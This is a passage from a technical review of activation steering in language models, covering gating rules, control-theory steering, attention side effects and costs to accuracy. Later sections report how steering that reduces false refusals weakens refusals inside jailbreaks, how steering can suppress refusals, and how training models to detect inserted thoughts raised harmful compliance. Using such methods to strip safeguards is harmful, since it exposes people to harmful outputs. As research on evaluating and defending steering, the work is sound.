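h' = h + 2a(m − y)d (reflection)

If m is 2, s is 6 and a is 1, both rules move a token at −2 to 6. A token at 1.9, just on the wrong side of m, also moves to 6 under the target rule, but only to 2.1 under reflection.

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods with system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or, in a second experiment, dismissive of people in distress. A judge model rated honesty and compassion from 0 to 100.

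| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Constant vector | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Reflection | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Under honesty steering, the target rule lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, more than the ungated constant vector did. Herbster and colleagues explain that on this model, the activations of neutral text such as MMLU questions lie near or below the honesty boundary. The gate therefore opens for text that needs no correction, and the target rule moves each of these tokens all the way to s. Reflection moves tokens near the boundary only slightly, so the score fell by about 3 points, but it also restored less honesty. Compassion steering did little harm with either rule, and on Qwen3.6-27B the target rule preserved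 general ability even under honesty steering.

The damage thus depends on where neutral text lies in activation space, and training a classifier only on honest and dishonest answers doesn't account for that. Dynamically scaled steering includes a control set, so its classifier learns to separate the unwanted behaviour from text that should stay as it is.

In the game Among Us, two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's share of wins from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with reflection. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because, they say, neither rule measurably reduces the model's capability. But the target rule lowers Llama's score on MMLU, so the impostors may have lost partly because they played worse, which makes the result with reflection better evidence that honesty helped the crew win.

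Steering only the answer tokens had a much weaker effect. With the target rule, honesty fell from 77 to 42, while the judge's coherence rating rose only from 87 to 89. Steering seems to work partly by weakening the effect of the malicious instructions as the model processes them.

Gates helped most in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with the constant vector but stayed stable with reflection.

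### Staying within a normal range

Steering applied at the right moment can still be too strong. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) computes, for each token, the largest steering strength that keeps the activation within the range typical of the target behaviour. The method collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour. It then measures how far a new activation lies from their average using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by the spread of the collected activations along it. The limit is the distance within which 95% of the collected activations lie.

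Suppose the typical activations centre on (4, 0) with a spread of 1 in both directions, the limit is 2, and the steering vector is (1, 0). An activation at (0, 0) gets a strength of 6, which takes it to the far edge of the permitted region. An activation at (7, 0) is already past that edge, so it gets −1. No strength can bring an activation at (0, 3) into the region, so the method chooses 4, which brings it closest. An activation at (3, 0) is well inside the region but still gets a strength of 3, because the method limits steering without testing whether a token needs it.

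Averaged over six models and three tasks with free-form answers, in-distribution steering corrected a net 55% of the responses that lacked the target behaviour, compared with 32% for a constant vector. Its perplexity was slightly higher, at 4.7 against 4.3. An earlier method, MERA, sets the steering strength in proportion to how far the activation falls short of a threshold, with no upper limit. When the task was to make Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests, MERA's perplexity reached 27.5, compared with 5.4 for in-distribution steering. On Gemma 2 2B, MERA could reduce an answer to scattered fragments of words.

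A steered model may lose knowledge even when its perplexity stays low, as another of these experiments suggests. Vogels and colleagues tried to raise MMLU accuracy by steering from prompts that a model answered wrongly towards prompts it answered correctly. Four models improved somewhat, but Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by 49% of its original value and Qwen2.5 1.5B's by 28%. Steering with a constant vector changed accuracy much less in both. The drops may have occurred because the permitted region covers only the directions that account for 40% of the variance, so activations can leave the normal range in all the others.

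In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set a limit on one side only. They had three models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each. They subtracted the average over all characters from the average for the models' ordinary answers. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual role. Coding and how-to questions keep a model close to that role, while conversations with distressed users or about the model's own inner workings tend to move it away. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

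Activation capping corrects the component along this axis only when it falls below a floor f. If d is the axis scaled to length one,

h' = h + max(0, f − h·d)d

With a floor of 2, a component of 5 stays at 5, and a component of 1.5 rises to 2. The correction grows from zero at the floor, so a token just below it moves only slightly. For Qwen3 32B, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) gives the floor as the value below which a quarter of the calibration responses lie, applied in layers 46 to 53. Lu and colleagues chose this floor as the best compromise between safety and capability, and report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre responses without degrading capabilities. This is plausible because ordinary tasks keep the model near its usual role, where the floor should rarely take effect.

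However, normal activations vary by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that floors calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. If a language's normal activations lie below the English floor, capping changes them even when the model is behaving as it should. Honesty steering had the same problem with neutral text.

### Feedback from layer to layer

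In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat a model's layers as successive moments in time. The error r(k) is the usual steering vector at layer k. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this vector, so in engineering terms it is a proportional controller.

Proportional control usually leaves an error behind. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the error and steering removes half of whatever error it finds. The error settles at 2, because steering reduces it to 1 and the next layer raises it to 2 again. The standard remedy is to add two terms:

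u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1))

The second term, the integral, grows as long as an error persists, so it can cancel a constant disturbance, but it can also build up too much and overshoot. The third term, the derivative, reduces the push when the error is shrinking quickly. If the errors at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the vector added at the third layer has size 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65.

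On Gemma 2 2B, this PID steering reduced toxicity from 4.2% to 0.5%, while MMLU fell from 53.1 to 51.3 and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14.0 to 15.2. On Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell from 5.8% to 0.7%, MMLU fell from 65.3 to 64.5, and perplexity rose from 9.1 to 9.6. With only the proportional term, toxicity fell to 0.7% on Gemma and 1.2% on Llama, and MMLU scores were within half a point of those for PID. The integral and derivative terms therefore seem to improve steering with little further loss of knowledge, but they don't reduce the loss that proportional steering already causes. When Nguyen and colleagues used PID steering to suppress refusals, Gemma 2 9B's score on a shortened version of GSM8K fell from 83.2 to 79.2, a slightly larger loss than with the ordinary refusal direction.

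PID steering computes its errors from averages over training prompts, before the model sees the user's text, so every prompt gets the same vectors whether or not it needs steering. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, therefore call it effectively open-loop, meaning it works without live feedback. In their tests, the toxicity of Qwen2.5 14B was 3.5% with PID steering and 3.3% without steering.

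Their alternative measures the error while the model runs. At each layer, it compares the activation's component along the feature direction d with a desired value β and adds

u = (β − h·d)·Kd

The matrix K comes from a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared pushes over all layers. Computing K requires the Jacobian of each layer, which describes how a small change in the layer's input affects its output. Suppose a push at one layer doubles on its way through the next, while a push one layer later arrives unchanged. Pushes of 0.4 at the first layer and 0.2 at the second then raise the final value by 1 with the smallest sum of squares. The robot's pseudoinverse gives the same pushes for J = [2 1]. Like damping, the regulator also allows some error so that the pushes can be smaller.

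Computing new Jacobians for every text would take too long, so Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, around average activations, and reuse them. This works better the more similar a layer's Jacobians are across texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity in Gemma 2 2B reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones.

| Model | Toxicity (%) | MMLU, toxicity steering | Truthfulness | MMLU, truthfulness steering |
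|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.2 → 0.2 | 54.5 → 53.6 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.1 → 0.1 | 66.0 → 67.1 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 → 0.1 | 79.4 → 78.5 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.7 → 0.2 | 82.5 → 82.8 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

(Truthfulness is the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA multiplied by the share of informative ones.)

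Toxicity steering changed MMLU by only about a point, although the perplexity of Gemma's text rose from 9.0 to 12.3. Truthfulness steering lowered the MMLU scores of both Qwen models by about seven points. Skifstad and colleagues had tuned every method for its effect on the target behaviour, without considering MMLU. On Qwen2.5 14B, a rival method called ODESteer reached a truthfulness of 71.6 with an MMLU score of 78.1, so the regulator's last few points of truthfulness came with a large drop in MMLU.

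The cause may be the same as in honesty steering. The controller has no gate, so any ordinary exam question that lies far from the desired value β gets a large push. The Jacobian doesn't protect other abilities either. In the robot example, it would help the controller reach the second task efficiently, but no first task would limit the directions the controller may use. The regulator keeps its pushes small but doesn't steer them away from any particular direction.

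### Feedback from token to token

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fix both the steering strength and the share of tokens to steer, so that methods differ only in which tokens they choose. Their simpler gate steers the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the target behaviour. It can't distinguish a brief dip from a long drift, so they also built a gate with a memory. If e is how far the current token falls short of the desired alignment, and ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, the probability of steering the token is

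p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Let p₀ be 0.2, κ₁ be 0.1 and κ₂ be 0.3, and let each new token count for a fifth of the running average. If the text has been on target and one token falls short by 2, ē is 0.4 and the probability is 0.52. If the shortfall has been 2 for a long time, ē is also 2 and the probability is 1.

Fluency depended heavily on which tokens were steered. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it followed ordinary AlpacaEval instructions. The perplexity of its answers was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token was steered.

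| Share of tokens steered | Random tokens | Least aligned tokens | Gate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

When half the tokens were steered, one judge model chose the answers from the gate with memory over the unsteered ones in 56% of cases. It chose answers with every token steered over the unsteered ones in only 43%. A second judge model also favoured the gated answers. When the target was fear or sadness, steering half the tokens using the gate with memory achieved about 90% of the shift that came from steering every token. The gate's advantage over choosing tokens at random was greatest when it could steer only a few.

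These tests cover fluency, repetition, variety and instruction following, any of which can stay stable while knowledge or arithmetic gets worse. The gate also steers text that doesn't need it, because it only chooses the best places to apply a fixed share of steering. At a setting of 50%, it aims to steer half the tokens on AlpacaEval, even though few of those instructions invite toxic answers.

Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that their controller is stable, so the alignment doesn't swing ever more widely, provided the two constants κ₁ and κ₂ stay within certain limits. The proof assumes that the next token's alignment is a fixed fraction φ of the current one, plus a constant, some noise and a fixed gain g if the gate is open. In this model, the average shortfall that remains is proportional to

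1 / (1 − φ + g(κ₁ + κ₂))

With φ = 0.8, g = 0.5 and κ₁ = 0.2, raising κ₂ from 0 to 0.6 halves the shortfall. The shortfall never reaches zero, because the running average gives older errors less and less weight. The guarantee applies only to alignment with the steering direction, not to the model's other abilities.

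## Why stronger steering costs fluency and accuracy

Adjusting the steering strength to each token limits the damage but doesn't explain it. The damage can be severe even with a commercial tool at its default settings. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, which the company Goodfire built on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Many of these features match a recognisable concept. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and changes the values of those features.

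Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 such requests, from concise and humorous answers to authoritative and misleading ones, on two Llama models as they reasoned through 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. For comparison, they also put the requests in the prompt. A judge model rated each answer for the requested behaviour and for coherence on five-point scales.

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy (%) |
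|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1 |
| | Prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.3 |
| | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3 |
| | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| | Prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4 |
| | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0 |

Prompting did no harm, but on the 70B model it also barely changed the behaviour, so it wasn't compared with Auto Steer at equal effect. The harm from Auto Steer depended heavily on the request. The 8B model still got 60.8% of the questions right when steered to be concise, but only 24.7% when steered to be educational, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of this loss is broken text rather than lost knowledge, because an answer without the required answer tag counted as wrong. Sprejer and colleagues tried only the default strength, and a weaker setting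 might do less harm.

### Attention drawn to the wrong tokens

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace much of the damage to attention, at least for one kind of steering. A layer's attention part consists of many heads that work side by side. Each head computes three short vectors from every token's activation: a query, a key and a value. (These keys are not the MLP keys that AlphaEdit works with.) To update a token, the head compares that token's query q with the key k of every token so far:

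score = q·k / √n

where n is the number of entries in q. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted accordingly.

Luo and colleagues steer the queries instead of the residual stream. If v is the steering vector and a the steering strength, q becomes q + a·v, and each score changes by a(v·k)/√n. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so only differences count. The gap between the scores of tokens i and j changes by

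a·v·(kᵢ − kⱼ) / √n

In one example, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the customer wants to add a tip of 1/5. When steered towards power-seeking, Llama 3.1 8B replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided.

For example, suppose the key for "15" is (3, 1), the key for "1/5" is (3, −1), and ten less useful tokens all have the key (0, 0). Steering adds a·v = (−1, 1) to the query (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). Without the factor √n, the scores are 3, 3 and ten zeros before steering, and 1, −1 and ten zeros after it.

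| Added to the query | Attention to "15" | Attention to "1/5" | Attention to the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| (−1, 1) | 21% | 3% | 76% |
| (0, 1) | 76% | 10% | 14% |

The full vector moves most of the attention from the two numbers to the other tokens. Without its first component, the vector still changes the attention weights, but the two numbers' combined share of attention stays the same.

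### Removing the harmful component

The method that Luo and colleagues propose, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), looks for that harmful component in each head. It runs the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary texts, a quarter of them school mathematics, and finds the focus tokens, the smallest set that receives 80% of a head's attention. The rest are tail tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. SKOP then averages over many pairs of one focus and one tail token:

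S = average of (k_focus − k_tail)(k_focus − k_tail)ᵀ

The expected squared change in the gap between a focus score and a tail score is a²vᵀSv/n, so steering changes this gap most along the leading eigenvectors of S. SKOP projects out of v the fewest eigenvectors that account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues.

In the example, the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so S has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The direction (1, 0) accounts for exactly 90%. Removing it turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1), the vector in the last row of the table.

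Luo and colleagues tried to protect all attention weights by applying AlphaSteer's projector to keys. This largely removed the steering effect as soon as the projector blocked directions that accounted for 20% of the variation among keys. Steering a query can act only by changing attention, so it has no effect if every attention weight is protected. In the example, the keys vary in both directions, so only the zero vector would leave every weight unchanged. SKOP therefore gives up part of the protection.

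SKOP still allows some changes in attention that can matter. In the example, the share of attention on "1/5" drops from 40% to 10%, although the focus tokens as a group gain. SKOP projects the vector in only a fifth of the heads, those with the highest vᵀSv/‖v‖², and leaves the full vector in the others. It protects where a head attends on texts like those in the sample. This is closer to the model's output than the inputs AlphaEdit protects, but it still doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

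On Llama 3.1 8B, SKOP kept nearly all the effect of plain query steering with only a fraction of the loss in other abilities. A judge rates power-seeking from 1 to 4, and truthfulness is the TruthfulQA score. IFBench tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, ARC tests science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

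| Method | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Constant vector, residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Plain query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SADI (adapts to the input) | 2.58 | 75.9 | 15.5 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

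Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength only for its effect on the target behaviour, so the table probably shows the most damage the rival methods do. SADI and the constant vector also made the model considerably more truthful than SKOP did. But SKOP kept its advantage over plain query steering at every strength they tried. Even with SKOP, the model's score fell by almost nine points on GSM8K, though they used only 100 problems from that test.

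The attention measurements fit the explanation. At a strength of 4, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases with the plain vector and in 10% with SKOP. At a strength of 5, the model wrongly claimed that information was missing from 11 of 100 mathematics problems with the plain vector and from one with SKOP, while its power-seeking scores were almost equal with both (2.50 and 2.43).

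Long texts are a harder test because the few relevant tokens compete with thousands of others. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it looked up a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens of filler. The model found the fact in 97.8% of cases without steering, 72.6% with plain query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

As with AlphaSteer, the choice of sample matters. Average utility on the four tests was 55.5 with the mixed sample, 42.7 when the 4,000 texts came only from reading-comprehension exercises, and 26.6 with plain query steering.

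### Direction or length?

Adding a vector also changes an activation's length, which might cause further damage. Some methods therefore rotate the activation towards the steering direction and keep its length fixed. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that addition and ablation are also rotations once the length is fixed.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first checked whether a concept such as positive sentiment is encoded in an activation's direction or its length, and found that it is evidently in the direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier recognised sentiment in short film reviews with 92.5% accuracy from the full activations, 92.4% after they had scaled every activation to length one, and 53.4% from the length alone.

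They then rotated every token's activation until its cosine similarity with the steering direction had a chosen value, and multiplied its length by a chosen factor. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the gain in the target behaviour in percentage points, averaged over truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment tasks.

| Cosine similarity | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length | Gain, same length | Gain, 1.2 times the length |
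|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At strong steering, making the activation longer reduces the damage. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that a fixed length leaves too little room for everything else the activation represents. For example, suppose an activation is (0, 10), where the first entry measures the concept and the second stands for the rest. Rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction keeps its length at 10 and gives about (7, 7.1), so the rest shrinks by almost a third. Plain addition reaches the same angle at (9.8, 10), which has length 14 and leaves the rest unchanged.

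The angle accounts for far more of the damage than the length, though. With the longer activation, perplexity at a cosine of 0.7 is still 83.5 times the normal value, and most of the benefit was already present at a cosine of 0.3. Shrinking the activation back to its original length after adding a fixed vector also made little difference. Aparin and Gaintseva found that turning only the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, with the length and cosine fixed, raised perplexity by about 22%.

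Luo and colleagues ran controls to separate the effect of the added vector's direction from that of its length. They steered all heads of Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness and varied only the steering applied to the riskiest fifth of them. They measured utility as the average of HellaSwag and GSM8K scores.

| Vector in the riskiest fifth of heads | Truthfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 65.6 | 29.3 |
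| Full vector, shortened to the length of SKOP's | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| None | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| SKOP's vector | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| (Unsteered model) | 46.1 | 72.9 |

Luo and colleagues steered only these heads, using only the component that SKOP removes, scaled up to the length of the part SKOP keeps. Utility fell to 28.2. The two vectors had the same length and produced nearly the same truthfulness, but utility differed by 26 points, so the direction must be responsible.

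These results don't rule out that length matters in query steering, because the control fixes the length of the added vector but not of the resulting query. They also don't show that attention causes the damage when one steers the residual stream, which changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs together. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers a more general account for that case. It measures how sharply behaviour responds to small changes of the steering vector in each direction, and finds a few directions in which the response is extreme and varies erratically between inputs. On three of four tasks, the usual steering vector, a difference of averages, steered the model the wrong way at most layers.

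### Repetition and instruction tuning

When steering makes a model less fluent, the model often repeats itself. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered four small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to write about 60 everyday concepts in reply to prompts such as "Tell a story". One model steered towards carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." A judge model would find the concept in such text, so a test that measures only the target behaviour would count it as a success.

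Perplexity can also miss this failure. Macocco and colleagues used a separate model to compute the perplexity of the steered text, and it had zero correlation with the judge's fluency ratings. A passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, because repetition is easy to predict, while a well-written sentence about a rabbit had 17.5. The share of distinct words in a text was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.81. Aparin and Gaintseva's perplexities don't have this flaw, because they measure how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote.

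Macocco and colleagues tested each model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the untuned models, three steering methods introduced the concepts but made the text less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. The same methods hardly introduced the concepts in the tuned models, whose text stayed fluent and was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text. They also reduced toxicity less in the tuned models, though this difference was smaller than the one for concepts.

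Steering can still work on instruction-tuned models, since AlphaSteer and SKOP both changed such models considerably. The steering here may have been too weak, as the undamaged text suggests, or it may be harder to steer an assistant away from the topic of its prompt than to change other aspects of its behaviour.

Prompting and brief fine-tuning introduced concepts more successfully than steering and produced better text, but all three steering methods were better at removing toxicity. Prompting's good results in the Auto Steer comparison, where every request was to add a style, may therefore not carry over to suppressing a behaviour.

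### Models that notice or undo steering

Steering can also fail because later layers cancel it. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a single layer changed the activations there, but that the change disappeared within a few layers and didn't affect the model's behaviour. Steering a range of layers carried the change through to the output.

Some models correct themselves partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated feature. Llama 3.3 70B, steered towards body positions, began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on. It started over in 7.4% of its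 steered answers and improved in about half of these, or 3.8% of all its steered answers. The other four models, all smaller, did so in less than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart.

The model can restart an off-topic answer without detecting the steering, because the text already written is enough to trigger a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of one of these answers to continue, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, against 2% to 3% for the steered model. Steering mainly makes the correction worse. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with half of the steered model's.

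Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Under continued steering, new text scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The on-topic passage accounts for only about half of the improvement. Perhaps a correction is a stronger cue than ordinary text, or perhaps something inside the model opposes the steering. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, so these features contribute to recovery. Instructing the model to get back on track if it went off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

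A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that the range of steering strengths that change a model's behaviour without ruining its text will narrow as models improve. Its author tried to make Gemma 3 models misidentify a bird, and the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test was small and used a simple vector, and the author asks for more rigorous ones. Macocco and colleagues also found steering less effective in larger Qwen3 models. However, McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether Llama 3.3 70B recovers from steering more often because of its size, its architecture or its training.

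There is also evidence that models can detect steering from their activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1, when told that someone might insert a thought, sometimes noticed and named the inserted concept before writing anything that could have revealed it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any such insertion, although its activations carried a clear signal of it. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9% of insertions instead of 0.3%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

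Training a model to detect steering doesn't help the model withstand it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report insertions into their activations, and the best detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. They then steered five of these models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often than before the training, with the rate for Gemma 2 9B rising from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models produce gibberish, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also made Qwen2.5 32B comply with more harmful requests when it wasn't being steered, from 1% before training to 23% after.

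## Refusals that weaken as a side effect of steering

Tests of general ability and lists of plainly harmful requests can both miss weakened refusals. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) therefore divides specificity, the extent to which steering changes only the target behaviour, into three kinds and tests each in two experiments.

| Specificity | What should survive | When reducing false refusals | When making answers follow a supplied text |
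|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated skills | Perplexity, MMLU, GSM8K | Perplexity, MMLU, GSM8K |
| Control | Closely related behaviour | Refusing harmful requests | Answering from memory when there is no text |
| Robustness | The same related behaviour under adversarial or shifted inputs | Refusing harmful requests inside jailbreaks | Answering correctly when the text is irrelevant |

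They also reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks for steering. Eight included a test of general specificity, two a test of control (one only partial), and none a test of robustness.

### Fewer false refusals, weaker defences

Goyal and Daumé III steered four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmless prompts that look harmful. Four of the five methods they compared add a vector: the usual difference of averages, the weights of a linear classifier, and two vectors found by training. The training data for these four also included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the vectors would preserve justified refusals.

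The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, uses projection to protect justified refusals. It computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones, removes part of their overlap from the false-refusal direction, and ablates the resulting direction from the activations.

The table shows the results for the difference of averages, in percent. "Safety" is 100 minus the harm score given by Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content. For the last column, the researchers combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks.

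| Model | Version | Harmless prompts answered | MMLU | Safety, direct requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 43 | 55 | 97 | 55 |
| | Steered | 58 | 48 | 93 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsteered | 52 | 62 | 88 | 60 |
| | Steered | 86 | 59 | 86 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unsteered | 64 | 49 | 95 | 92 |
| | Steered | 95 | 50 | 87 | 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unsteered | 35 | 29 | 92 | 60 |
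| | Steered | 54 | 29 | 96 | 44 |

The other methods gave similar results. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, safety on direct requests dropped significantly in only four, by 7 to 10 points, while safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20, by 5 to 30 points. Partial orthogonalisation lowered safety by at most 3 points on direct requests but by 9 to 25 points under jailbreaks. It protects the direction associated with justified refusals of plain harmful requests, which it computes from a sample that contained no jailbreaks.

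General ability mostly held up, except that one of the trained vectors lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 62 to 33. The mathematics results are weak evidence of whether steering harms mathematical ability, because even the unsteered models scored very low. Qwen2.5 7B got 19% on GSM8K here, compared with 96% in the AlphaSteer experiments. Gemma got 0%, mainly because it ignored the required answer format, so steering could not have lowered its score.

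Adding refused harmful requests to the training data hardly helped. With the difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points of jailbreak safety whether or not the data included them. For one trained vector on Qwen, adding them reduced the loss from 22 points to 5, but the vector also stopped working. Its effect on the share of harmless prompts answered went from a 36-point increase to a 2-point decrease.

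### Why jailbreaks suffer first

In Goyal and Daumé III's two-dimensional plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless prompts than direct harmful requests did. A vector that moves activations towards compliance therefore doesn't have to move them as far before the model answers.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a harm score w·h exceeds 1, where h is its activation. A direct harmful request scores 5, a harmless prompt that looks harmful scores 2, and a harmful request inside a jailbreak scores 1.8. Adding a·v to h changes every score by the same amount, a(w·v). If this amount is −1.5, the scores become 3.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The model still refuses the direct request and now answers the harmless prompt, but it also answers the jailbreak.

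Any steering strong enough to get the harmless prompt answered also gets the jailbreak answered, because the harmless prompt has to drop by at least 1 and the jailbreak by only 0.8. A method like AlphaSteer, whose added vector depends on the prompt, isn't bound by this limit, but it would need some other feature that distinguishes the two prompts. Such a feature may exist in dimensions that the two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

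Goyal and Daumé III consider adding jailbreaks to the data used to tune the steering, but doubt that this would protect against new kinds of attack.

### Answers that follow the text too closely

Language models sometimes ignore a text they have been given and answer from memory. In their second experiment, Goyal and Daumé III tried to correct this using questions with altered source texts. One question asks who won the NCAA basketball championship in 1994. The true answer is Arkansas, but the altered text names Duke, so the model should answer "Duke". In the robustness test, the text instead mentions that Kentucky won in 1996, and the model should still answer "Arkansas".

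The table gives the share of correct answers before and after steering with the difference of averages.

| Model | Altered text | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

All five methods improved the first score in every model and lowered the last one by 10 to 25 points. The three smaller models lost almost all their ability to ignore an irrelevant text.

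One could object that this is the target behaviour applied where it doesn't belong. The training examples included texts the models should follow and questions with no text, but no texts they should ignore, so the vector may simply make a model follow any text it is given. The same objection applies to false refusals, where steering increases compliance in general. Either way, most of these vectors would have counted as precise under the first two tests.

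### Steering for usefulness

Those experiments steered refusal or something close to the behaviour that broke, but refusals can also weaken when the steering is for something unrelated, such as the format of an answer. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors that a company might use in a product. The first makes a model more compliant, and comes from 100 harmless instructions, each paired once with the beginning of a refusal and once with the beginning of a helpful answer. The second makes a model answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read, and comes from 400 prompts with and without a request for that format.

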